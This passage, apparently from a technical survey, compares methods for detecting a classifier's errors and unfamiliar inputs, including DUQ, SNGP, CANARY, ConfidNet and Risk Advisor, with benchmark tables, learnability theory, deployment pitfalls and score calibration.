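$$z_k(x) = \sum_i a_{ik} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Training sets the weights $a_{ik}$, and $\ell$ plays the same role as $\sigma$ in DUQ. Far from every example, all the similarities approach zero, so the logits do too and the softmax probabilities become equal. An ordinary ReLU network tends to do the opposite. In practice SNGP replaces the sum with a fixed set of random wave functions that approximate it, so it doesn't need to store the examples. Its uncertainty score for $K$ classes is

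$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

With ten classes, the uncertainty is about 0.01 when one logit is 7 and the other nine are 0, and 0.5 when all ten are 0. This uncertainty is the energy score on a different scale, computed from logits that shrink as inputs move away from the training data.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that DUQ and DDU both require changes to the model. DDU needs them only for spectral normalisation. Its densities can be fitted to the features of an ordinary network, but the risk of feature collapse is then greater.

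### Do unfamiliar features predict errors?

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these methods rank correct predictions above incorrect ones when the data change. They trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested it on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and tested them on corrupted photographs and on scenes from a driving simulator in which the sun set or rain fell. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect labels.

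| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU (density only) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DUQ failed to train on the other three tasks. Postels and colleagues attributed the failure on CIFAR-100 to the centroids, which become noisy when each class has few examples.

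DDU's density did worse than the softmax entropy everywhere, and in the simulator it did worse than chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, fading daylight may change the features of every patch of road, so the density falls even where the network still labels the road correctly. Their test shows that density can't replace the entropy, though it is somewhat unfair to DDU, which was designed to use both.

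SNGP was the best of the three. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beat the softmax entropy, but in the simulator the two performed almost equally. They suggest that SNGP did better because it estimates uncertainty from the class predictions rather than from the features alone.

They also varied the strength of the constraints against collapse and tested the networks on rotated digits. If the constraints worked as intended, stronger ones should have improved the ranking of errors. Constraint strength correlated positively with ranking quality for SNGP (0.58), but negatively for DDU (−0.30) and DUQ (−0.83). One possible reason is that the constraints preserve ordinary distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of similarity between images.

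Newer networks have not rescued feature distances. Shin and Kim tested them in 2026 on ImageNet classifiers, using 75 combinations of corruption type and strength and two collections of naturally difficult images. These are the average AUROCs for separating right from wrong labels:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
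| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The third row shows a 2025 refinement that rescales every feature vector to the same length. It helped on two of these networks but scored well below the MSP on all of them. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance ranked wrong predictions as more typical than right ones more than half the time. Gogulapati's feature-distance score for ShiftGuard was also weak.

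### CANARY

A score that performs poorly on its own may still be useful in combination with the MSP. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, is designed to extract from the features only the information that the MSP leaves out.

Their argument starts with a small change $\delta$ to the features. The MSP changes by approximately $g \cdot \delta$, where

$$g = p_1 \left( w_1 - \sum_k p_k w_k \right)$$

and $w_k$ is the row of last-layer weights for class $k$, with class 1 as the predicted one. A change perpendicular to $g$ leaves the MSP almost the same. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so at any given point the MSP responds to one direction and ignores 767 others.

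The direction differs from input to input, and a larger change can affect the MSP in other ways. Any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's, also has only one such direction. The argument therefore shows that the features can contain additional information, but only experiments can show whether any of it helps predict errors.

CANARY computes its score in four steps.

**Remove the main directions.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. CANARY keeps the top $K = 512$ of them as the columns of $V$ and subtracts that part of the features:

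$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector. For ViT-B/16, the residual $r(x)$ has 256 dimensions. Shin and Kim expect the removed directions to contain most of what separates the classes, which the MSP already uses.

**CANARY measures distance within the predicted class.** If the network predicts "cat", CANARY compares the image's residual with those of correctly classified training images of cats and takes the distance $d(x)$ to the 100th nearest. It ignores how close the image is to examples of other classes.

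CANARY converts both scores to percentiles so that they share a scale. The typicality score $s_r$ is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than $d(x)$. A value of 0.02 means that 98% of those images are at least as close to their neighbours as $x$ is to its own. CANARY converts the MSP in the same way to get $s_m$.

**Combine the percentiles.** The final score is

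$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ that gives the best AUROC on half of the clean validation images, check it on the other half, and average over five random splits.

Consider a confident but atypical input with $s_m = 0.9$ and $s_r = 0.02$, and a less confident but typical one with 0.5 and 0.6. With $w = 0.8$, they score

$$0.8 \ln 0.9 + 0.2 \ln 0.02 \approx -0.87 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \ln 0.5 + 0.2 \ln 0.6 \approx -0.66$$

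so CANARY trusts the less confident prediction more. The logarithm makes this possible, because it falls steeply as a percentile approaches zero. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are about −0.30 and −0.68, and the order is the same as with the MSP alone.

### Where CANARY helped

CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 tests, and in the other three its excess AURC was worse by at most 0.0001. Many of the gains were also tiny, so the count makes the improvement look larger than it was. On ViT-B/16, for example, CANARY raised the average AUROC on noisy images from 0.8575 to 0.8577.

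The gains were larger where the MSP was weaker. For ViT-B/16, the best weight on the MSP was 0.95, and average excess AURC fell only from 0.0582 to 0.0578. For EfficientNet-B4, which had the weakest MSP of the five networks, the best weight was 0.70, and average excess AURC fell from 0.0875 to 0.0780. To check whether the network design explained this, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their final training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.42. An engineer can therefore estimate from clean validation images whether CANARY is worth adding.

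On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded the MSP's in 136 of 150 settings and was at most 0.0004 lower in the rest. The detector adds about 50 microseconds per image and, for ImageNet on ViT-B/16, stores 0.6 gigabytes of residuals.

Shin and Kim also tested the design choices separately. On the residuals of ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class rather than with all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with the MSP. Both the MSP and the distance from the predicted class partly measure how clearly an image belongs to that class. Using the predicted class still mattered on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify. On that dataset, combining the MSP with the distance from all classes did worse than the MSP alone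 on ViT-B/16.

Distances in the full feature space tend to add little because of the same overlap. Shin and Kim combined the MSP with a score that measures how badly the main directions reconstruct an image's whole feature vector, regardless of class. The combination lowered the AUROC in six of eight tests.

However, removing the main directions may matter less than Shin and Kim suggest. On Swin-B, CANARY raised the average AUROC by about 0.008, but changing how many directions were removed, from none to 512, changed the result by less than 0.001. With none removed, the detector uses the full features, so most of the gain must come from comparing the image with neighbours in its predicted class and combining that distance with the MSP. The projection mainly makes the stored vectors smaller.

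CANARY can't detect a shifted input that looks typical of the wrong class. A dog whose features match those of correctly classified cats has many close neighbours among the cats and may also have a high MSP.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

Researchers designed most feature distances to detect OOD inputs, which Guérin and colleagues argue is a different task from detecting errors. Li and colleagues also argue that the usual scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature distance measures whether an input has unusual features, and the MSP measures doubt about which familiar label fits.

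To see how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from similar photographs of new classes. More than 5% error remained even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. This error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, is a limit only on linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

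Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar data would appear.

Modelling the familiar data more accurately doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally likely, although 2 is far more typical of the unfamiliar inputs. Its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.855. Ranking inputs by value, with higher values treated as more unfamiliar,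 gives 0.921. A completely wrong model that places the familiar data infinitely far below 0 would produce the same ranking.

Some of these failures matter more than others for detecting errors. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. The networks are often uncertain about these photographs, and uncertainty scores separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. That is poor OOD detection, but an error detector may be right to flag both groups. The overlap between dogs and cats is more serious because the network mislabels every dog and its features provide little sign of the error.

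A classifier can be trained to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs directly by adding an "anything else" class, but this requires suitable examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. In another test, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

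### What familiar data alone can teach

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible rule for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

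They proved that this is impossible if every pair of distributions is allowed, because some pairs overlap. Suppose a region contains 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the region causes mistakes on 0.5% of inputs and rejecting it causes mistakes on 9.9%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting it causes mistakes on 25% and rejecting it on 5%. It is therefore better to accept the region in the first case and reject it in the second, although the training data are the same in both.

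Even without overlap, a finite sample leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be a familiar kind that the sample missed or an unfamiliar kind. Fang and colleagues proved that learning remains impossible in this case for rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. The number of possible digital images is finite, but that helps little in practice because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32 by 32 colour images.

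They also found that learning is possible under some conditions, for example when the familiar data come from one of a finite number of distributions and, for each one, a single rule works nearly as well as possible for all the unfamiliar data that could accompany it. They conclude that no one should expect a universal detector and that different settings need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic. Fang and colleagues require one sample size to be enough for every distribution considered. Garov and Chaudhuri let the number of examples depend on the distribution, so more complicated distributions can require more. Even then, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It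 becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart.

The rule that achieves this accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, so the theory gives such detectors some support.

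The number of examples needed can still be enormous. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes 8 cubes half as wide in three dimensions and about $10^{154}$ in 512, although real features probably fill only a small part of that space. The gap must also exist in the space the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated by their pixels, but Li and colleagues' network mapped them to overlapping features, so more photographs of cats would not have made the dogs detectable from those features.

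## Can a detector be added to any network?

Keeping dogs and cats apart in a network's features means changing how the network learns them. An operator who has bought a finished network can't do that, and one who sends images to a vendor's server may get nothing back except labels. Detectors differ in how much of the network they need. From least to most:

- Some need only outputs. The logit margin requires the raw class scores, while a method called Risk Advisor works with the predicted labels alone.
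- Feature distances, including CANARY, also need the penultimate features.
- A few need gradients or weights. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, cite an auditing method by Schulam and Saria that uses the model's gradients and second derivatives.
- The most demanding designs need new training. DUQ and SNGP do, and so does anchored training, a method for networks that output numbers.

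More access doesn't guarantee a better detector, as plain feature distances did worse than the MSP in Shin and Kim's tests.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

An ensemble usually averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. Five networks take about five times the training, storage and computation of one. An already trained network can serve as the first member, but adding the other four requires its training data and procedure. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) describes the resources needed as considerable in both training and use.

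Dropout sampling needs only one set of weights, so storage doesn't grow. It runs the same input many times, switches off a different random selection of units each time, and averages the results. Thirty full runs take about thirty times the computation of one. The network should also have dropout layers, which switch off units at random during training. Without them, the network isn't trained to work with units missing, and the spread of its outputs may be a poor guide to its errors.

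Achanta and Tagasovska write that both methods require a special loss function or a modified architecture. The claim is too strong for ensembles of classifiers, since each member can be an ordinary network with the ordinary loss. It holds for common ensembles that predict a number, where each network must output a spread as well as a value.

The extra computation that ensembles need is partly justified, because they had the highest AUROC in all four comparisons by Postels and colleagues. The case for dropout sampling is weaker. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, found that it raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.929 on photographs of house numbers. They scored the averaged probabilities by entropy, which gives two equally spread sets of probabilities the same score even if one prediction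 is right and the other wrong. They designed their own method to tell such predictions apart using the network's features.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

ConfidNet, the method of Corbière and colleagues, is a second, smaller network trained to predict the true class probability (TCP), the softmax probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier calls a dog a cat with 90% confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9 but the TCP is at most 0.1.

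Because the class probabilities add up to one, a TCP above 1/2 means that the prediction is right, as no other class can have as much. With $K$ classes, a TCP below $1/K$ means that the prediction is wrong, because some other class must be above $1/K$. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, a true class with probability 0.45 is predicted if the other classes have 0.40 and 0.15, but not if one of them has 0.50.

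Nobody knows the correct class of a new input, so ConfidNet has to learn the TCP from labelled examples:

1. Freeze the classifier, run the training images through it, and record each image's penultimate features and TCP.
2. Train a network of five layers to predict the TCP from those features by minimising the squared error.
3. Copy the classifier's feature layers and train the copy further, together with the five new layers. The original layers still produce the label.

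The last step is optional. It improves the scores a little, but each image then has to pass through two sets of feature layers, which roughly doubles the computation.

These are the AUROCs on four sets of images. CamVid consists of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Trust Score, an earlier method, divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class.

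| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.861 | 0.846 |
| Trust Score | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.683 |
| ConfidNet | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.863 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet beat the MSP every time, but by no more than 0.006. Trust Score did poorly on CamVid, but it used only a small sample of the training pixels because computing distances to all of them would have taken too long. Corbière and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which reflects how many of the flagged predictions are errors. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised this from the MSP's 0.454 to 0.499.

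Training on TCP can, in principle, teach the second network to rank predictions in the wrong order. A network that minimised the squared error perfectly would output the average TCP of inputs with the same features. If the classifier's probabilities were exact, that average would be $\sum_k p_k^2$. An input with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would then score 0.505, while one with 0.6 for the top class and 0.1 for each of four others would score 0.40. The second prediction is more likely to be right, yet it gets the lower score. In practice, overconfidence hides the problem because it pushes most TCPs close to 0 or 1, where they are nearly equivalent to labels of "wrong" or "right".

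When Corbière and colleagues trained on those labels directly, the precision-recall measure on CIFAR-10 was 0.480, compared with 0.499 for the TCP. They suggest that the TCP helps because it also grades correct answers. It distinguishes a correct answer at 0.55 from one at 0.99, which matters when there are few errors to learn from.

### Accurate networks make too few mistakes

Guérin and colleagues tested a 34-layer network that made only one mistake for every 393 right answers on its training images, which leaves a second model few mistakes to learn from. Those mistakes may also be unusual, since they come from the images the network did not fit.

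A classifier makes more typical errors on held-out images, but the held-out set has to stay small because it takes data away from the classifier's training. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the training set. With a simple network for handwritten digits, the precision-recall measure fell from 0.573 to 0.334. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.737 to 0.739.

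The difference comes from the number of errors in each set. The digit classifier was more than 97% accurate on both parts of the data, so the much smaller part contained far fewer errors. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.6% accurate on its training images but only 66.0% accurate on held-out ones, so it made almost as many errors on the 5,000 held-out images (about 1,700) as on the 45,000 training images (about 2,000).

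Another way to address the shortage is to create failures artificially. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, did this for networks that recognise actions from two inputs, video and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames). During training, they swap 32 to 256 of the video's feature values with values from the flow. The target for the scrambled example is a mixture of the true class and an extra "outlier" class. If they swap 64 values, the outlier class gets 64/256, or 25%, of the target.

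They add a penalty based on a pattern they found in all four of their datasets. When the combined prediction is wrong, its confidence is much more often below the confidence of one of the inputs taken alone. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as the confidences from the separate inputs and $c$ as the combined one, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0,\, c_1 - c) + \max(0,\, c_2 - c)\big)$$

For confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a combined confidence of 0.7, it is 0.1. Training can reduce it by lowering the 0.9, as Liu and colleagues intend, or by raising the 0.7, which would make an error look safer.

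The results suggest that the good effect is stronger. The MSP's AUROC rose from 0.883 to 0.920 on one dataset and by 0.017 to 0.028 on the other three, and accuracy improved slightly. Including artificial failures seems to matter more than exactly how they are made. On the first dataset, replacing feature values with zeros instead of swapping them gave an AUROC of 0.912, and replacing them with random noise gave 0.908. All of this requires retraining the network, so it doesn't help with a finished one.

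### Reading correctness from a language model

Language models make many mistakes on hard factual questions, which gives a second model enough errors to learn from. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. For Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public, they also recorded the internal activations just before the answer and fitted linear models to them.

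The activations predicted the model's confidence fairly well, accounting for 58% of its variance. They were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. The probability the model assigned to its answer reached 0.62, so access to the internals gave no advantage here. This test used a linear readout from one model on one set of questions. A more flexible readout with more examples might detect a signal that this one missed.

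Anyone can add a detector of sorts to a closed language model by including an option not to answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right without that option. With it, the model declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain given how many questions it declined. Its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on separate questions, so an operator who can read them would probably do better by setting a threshold on them.

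### When only the labels are available

Risk Advisor, the method of Lahoti and colleagues, needs the classifier's training examples and predicted labels, but not its probabilities or features. It marks each prediction as right or wrong, then trains ten models to predict the mark from the original input. Each model is a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. The ten models start from different random seeds and use random subsets of the data, so they tend to disagree where examples are sparse.

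Let $p_m$ be the probability of error from model $m$, $\bar p$ the average over all ten, and $H$ the entropy in bits. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If all ten models give 0.5, the noise term is 1 and the disagreement is 0. If five give 0.1 and five give 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the noise term is 0.47 and the disagreement 0.53. An operator could abstain in the first case and collect more data in the second.

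The final score is $\bar p + H(\bar p)$, and it behaves oddly. It rises until $\bar p$ reaches 2/3 and then falls, so a prediction that is certain to be wrong scores 1.0, the same as one with a 23% chance of being wrong. Lahoti and colleagues took the idea from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the true label can be:

$$H(Y \mid x) \leq H(\bar p) + \bar p\, \log_2(K - 1)$$

With three classes, the right-hand side is exactly their score. The score measures uncertainty about the label, and knowing that one label is wrong removes some of that uncertainty. But $\bar p$ alone would be a more natural choice for detecting failures. The fault may rarely matter, because an accurate classifier makes few predictions with an estimated error probability above 2/3.

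On neural networks, the score had an AUROC of 0.80 on CIFAR-10, against 0.78 for the MSP, and 0.92 against 0.90 on pictures of clothing. It never did worse than the MSP in nine such comparisons, but seven of the gains were 0.02 or less. The one large gain, 0.75 against 0.57, came from a network trained to rate white wines and tested on reds. Gains were often bigger for simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression on law school records (0.83 against 0.70).

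Like ConfidNet, Risk Advisor needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from. It is also designed for operators who have the training data, which vendors often keep private. An operator without that data could run the classifier on their own labelled examples and train the trees on those.

### A statistical model of the last hidden layer

For a network that predicts a number, Tagasovska and colleagues leave the network alone and model how its last hidden features vary together with the target. Their tool is the copula, which separates the behaviour of each variable from the relationship between them. For two variables, the joint density is

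$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1)\, f_2(x_2)\, c\big(F_1(x_1), F_2(x_2)\big)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the densities of the variables on their own and $F_1$ and $F_2$ convert values into percentiles. The copula density $c$ equals 1 everywhere if the variables are independent. If large flats tend to be expensive, it exceeds 1 where both size and price are at a high percentile. A vine copula extends this to many variables by combining two-variable copulas in a series of trees.

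The method then produces two intervals for each prediction:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the features of the last hidden layer.
2. Fit a vine copula to those features and the target.
3. Draw many artificial datasets from the vine, and retrain a copy of the network's last layers on each.
4. Measure how much the copies disagree about a new input. This gives a confidence interval, which reflects missing knowledge.
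5. Use the vine to estimate the quantiles of the target, given the features of the new input. This gives a prediction interval, which reflects noise.

The confidence interval is $\hat f(x) \pm r \cdot \mathrm{SE}(x)$, where SE is the standard error across the copies. The multiplier $r$ is large enough that the band contains the deviations at all the chosen inputs at once in 95% of the simulations.

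To get the prediction interval, the vine weights each training target by how often such a target occurs with features like those of the new input. Suppose five flats cost 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros a night and have weights of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Starting from the cheapest flat, the running total of the weights passes 0.1 at 20 euros and 0.9 at 40 euros, so the 80% interval runs from 20 to 40 euros.

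Tagasovska and colleagues tested the method on prices for 36,367 flats in Barcelona, aiming for 95% coverage:

| Method | Test coverage | Average width (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Vine copula | 95% | 191 |
| Ensemble | 98% | 469 |
| Dropout sampling | 99% | 514 |
| Bayesian network | 99% | 646 |

The intervals also helped in deciding when to abstain. When predictions were withheld for the most uncertain fifth of the flats, the average error on the rest was about 18 euros, compared with more than 25 for the other three methods and 14 for a perfect ordering. But the other methods all assumed that noise follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit for prices if a few flats cost far more than the rest. Some of the advantage may come from dropping that assumption, which could also be done with an ensemble.

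The second test went less well. For a network that estimated the surface temperature of Lake Geneva, the intervals covered 97% of the training data but only 85% of the test data, so they missed three times as many test values as intended. Dropout sampling covered 86% with intervals about a degree wider. The network took so long to train that there were no repeat runs and no ensemble for comparison.

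The method is also hard to scale. A vine for 512 features and one target has 131,328 pairs. Tagasovska and colleagues keep only the first two to five trees and treat the remaining pairs as independent. Five trees leave 2,550 pairs. They also fit the vine to a random sample of the training data. For classification, they report only a small artificial problem with two input variables, so the method's value for large image classifiers is unknown. Because every copy starts from the same features, the confidence interval can't reveal an input whose features have collapsed onto familiar ones.

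### Training the features to match a pattern

The surrogates of Achanta and Tagasovska require new training, in which the penultimate features learn to reproduce a black-and-white pattern for each class. With $s$ as the features and $q$ as the pattern of the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big[\, q_i \log s_i + (1 - q_i)\log(1 - s_i) \,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows as the features differ more from the pattern. For a new input, the uncertainty score is the average squared difference between the features and the pattern of the predicted class. For example, if the pattern is (1, 0, 0, 1), features of (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) score 0.025 and features of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) score 0.205.

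This resembles DUQ, except that a person fixes each class's reference point in advance, whereas DUQ's reference points move during training. The patterns can be pictures of numerals, so a person can see from a smudged "3" that the output is uncertain. They can also be orthogonal, so that no two classes share a bright pixel. That works for ten classes, but with 100 classes and 256 pixels, each class gets only two or three bright pixels.

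To test for missing evidence, Achanta and Tagasovska trained networks on one dataset and showed them another, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs for telling the two apart:

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Pattern mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| House numbers | 0.95 | 0.96 |
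| Average | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The difference between the averages is far smaller than the spread across datasets (standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.03). Without the handwritten digits, entropy would have the higher average, at 0.95 against 0.91 for the mismatch. In the harder test, with five familiar and five new classes from the same dataset, the mismatch averaged 0.86 and entropy 0.85.

The reported results for detecting errors are much more impressive, and harder to believe. The mismatch had an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10, against 0.761 for the MSP, and 0.9985 on CIFAR-100. But Achanta and Tagasovska computed these figures from 100 fixed thresholds between 0 and 1. Modern networks give many predictions an MSP above 0.99, and such a coarse grid treats them all as ties, which can make the MSP look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues and Corbière and colleagues both found an AUROC above 0.9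 for the MSP on CIFAR-10, though with other networks. The grid doesn't explain the near-perfect score on CIFAR-100, which no other detector has come close to, so that result needs repeating with exact thresholds.

### Running a detector in practice

Detectors vary greatly in running time. CANARY takes microseconds, while methods that use altered copies or dropout sampling require many full runs of the network. Storage also varies, from a single threshold for the MSP to the whole set of training features for a nearest-neighbour method.

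*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured computing time in QUORUM, a working system that combines five scores from three component models to judge whether an image was made by AI. One component took 4.2 seconds per image, about 90 times as long as the other two together. It supplied three of the five scores, and two of those three used around two-thirds of the computing time while adding almost nothing to accuracy on a test set of faces. QUORUM isn't a failure detector, but a failure detector with several parts would face the same problems.

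Retraining the network means rechecking or refitting the detector. Feature 37 in the new network may be unrelated to feature 37 in the old one, which would make distances from stored features meaningless, along with any vine copula fitted to those features. ConfidNet and Risk Advisor would go on predicting the old network's mistakes. Even a threshold on the MSP needs checking, since the new network may be more or less confident. A sensible precaution is to store the network's identifier with the detector and refuse to compute a score for a network with a different identifier.

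A detector may also need refitting when the data change. QUORUM's combining model, trained on a different collection of images, did slightly worse on the faces than its best component (an AUROC of 0.990 against 0.996). After Singh and colleagues refitted it on the faces, it reached 0.9985. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the real and artificial faces had different JPEG compression settings, which the refitted model could have used to tell them apart.

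The most dangerous faults were silent. In an early version of QUORUM, a component that couldn't read an image returned 0.0, which the rest of the system treated as "certainly real". If a failure detector made the same mistake, an MSP of 0 would make the system abstain, but a feature distance of 0 would make it trust the prediction, because a distance of 0 means that the input exactly matches a training example.

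Returning a special "not a number" value as the score isn't enough either. In most programming languages, checking whether that value is less than or greater than another number always gives false. A program that withholds predictions scoring below the threshold will therefore release this prediction, while a program that releases only predictions scoring at or above the threshold will withhold it.

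QUORUM's combining model accepted missing values, which caused a different problem. Singh and colleagues gave the system a single-pixel image, for which four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score gave a 0.019 probability that the image was artificial, but the system reported 0.9985. With all five scores missing, it reported 0.9995. The model's decision trees send missing values down a default branch, but the training data contained no missing values, so training had no basis for choosing those defaults.

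Ordinary testing would not have exposed this, because none of the 2,080 test images made a component fail. Three of the scores depended on the same preparation step, so all three disappeared when that step broke. In a separate incident, a fault in the software for one type of chip removed the same three scores for every image, and one document received 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the trained model that withholds a verdict unless at least two different kinds of component have produced a score. This rule makes the system abstain on the single-pixel image. On a second image, 4,096 pixels wide and 3 high, two kinds of component still worked, and averaging their scores gave 0.25 instead of the trained model's 0.9991. Those two cases are the only evidence for the rule, but it needs no training and anyone can inspect it.

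If a failure detector breaks, it should return an explicit "no score", and the system should withhold the prediction. The system should record these cases separately from ordinary abstentions, because a low score is a reason to have a person examine the input, while a run of missing scores means the detector needs repair.

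## How does a score become a probability or a guarantee?

A detector's score may be on any scale. It might be a feature distance of 14, a logit margin of 3.2 or an overconfident MSP. Someone who has to act on the score would rather have an error probability. A safety rule may require more, such as a guarantee that at most 5% of released predictions are wrong. Both need a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training.

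### Fitting error rates to scores

Histogram binning divides the scores into ranges, called bins, and measures the error rate in each bin on calibration data. If 200 calibration predictions have an MSP between 0.8 and 0.9 and 50 of them are wrong, every new prediction in that range gets an error probability of 25%. This works for any score, but the detector can no longer rank predictions within the same bin. Narrower bins preserve more of the ranking but contain fewer examples, which makes each error rate less certain.

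Isotonic regression fits the width of the bins to the data. It assumes only that the error rate never rises as confidence rises. Suppose four groups of 100 predictions, from least to most confident, have error rates of 30%, 12%, 16% and 2%. The rise from 12% to 16% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both an error rate of 14%.

A logistic fit assumes that the error probability follows an S-shaped curve:

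$$P(\text{error} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

The curve has only two parameters to fit, so a small calibration set is often enough, and a negative $b$ keeps the inputs in their original order. But if the real error rates don't follow such a curve, more examples won't remove the mismatch.

The same kind of fit can combine several scores. Gogulapati combined the MSP and entropy in one fit and added a feature distance in another. Adding the distance reduced the calibration gap from 2.6% to 1.9%, but it also made the probabilities worse at ranking errors, reducing the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

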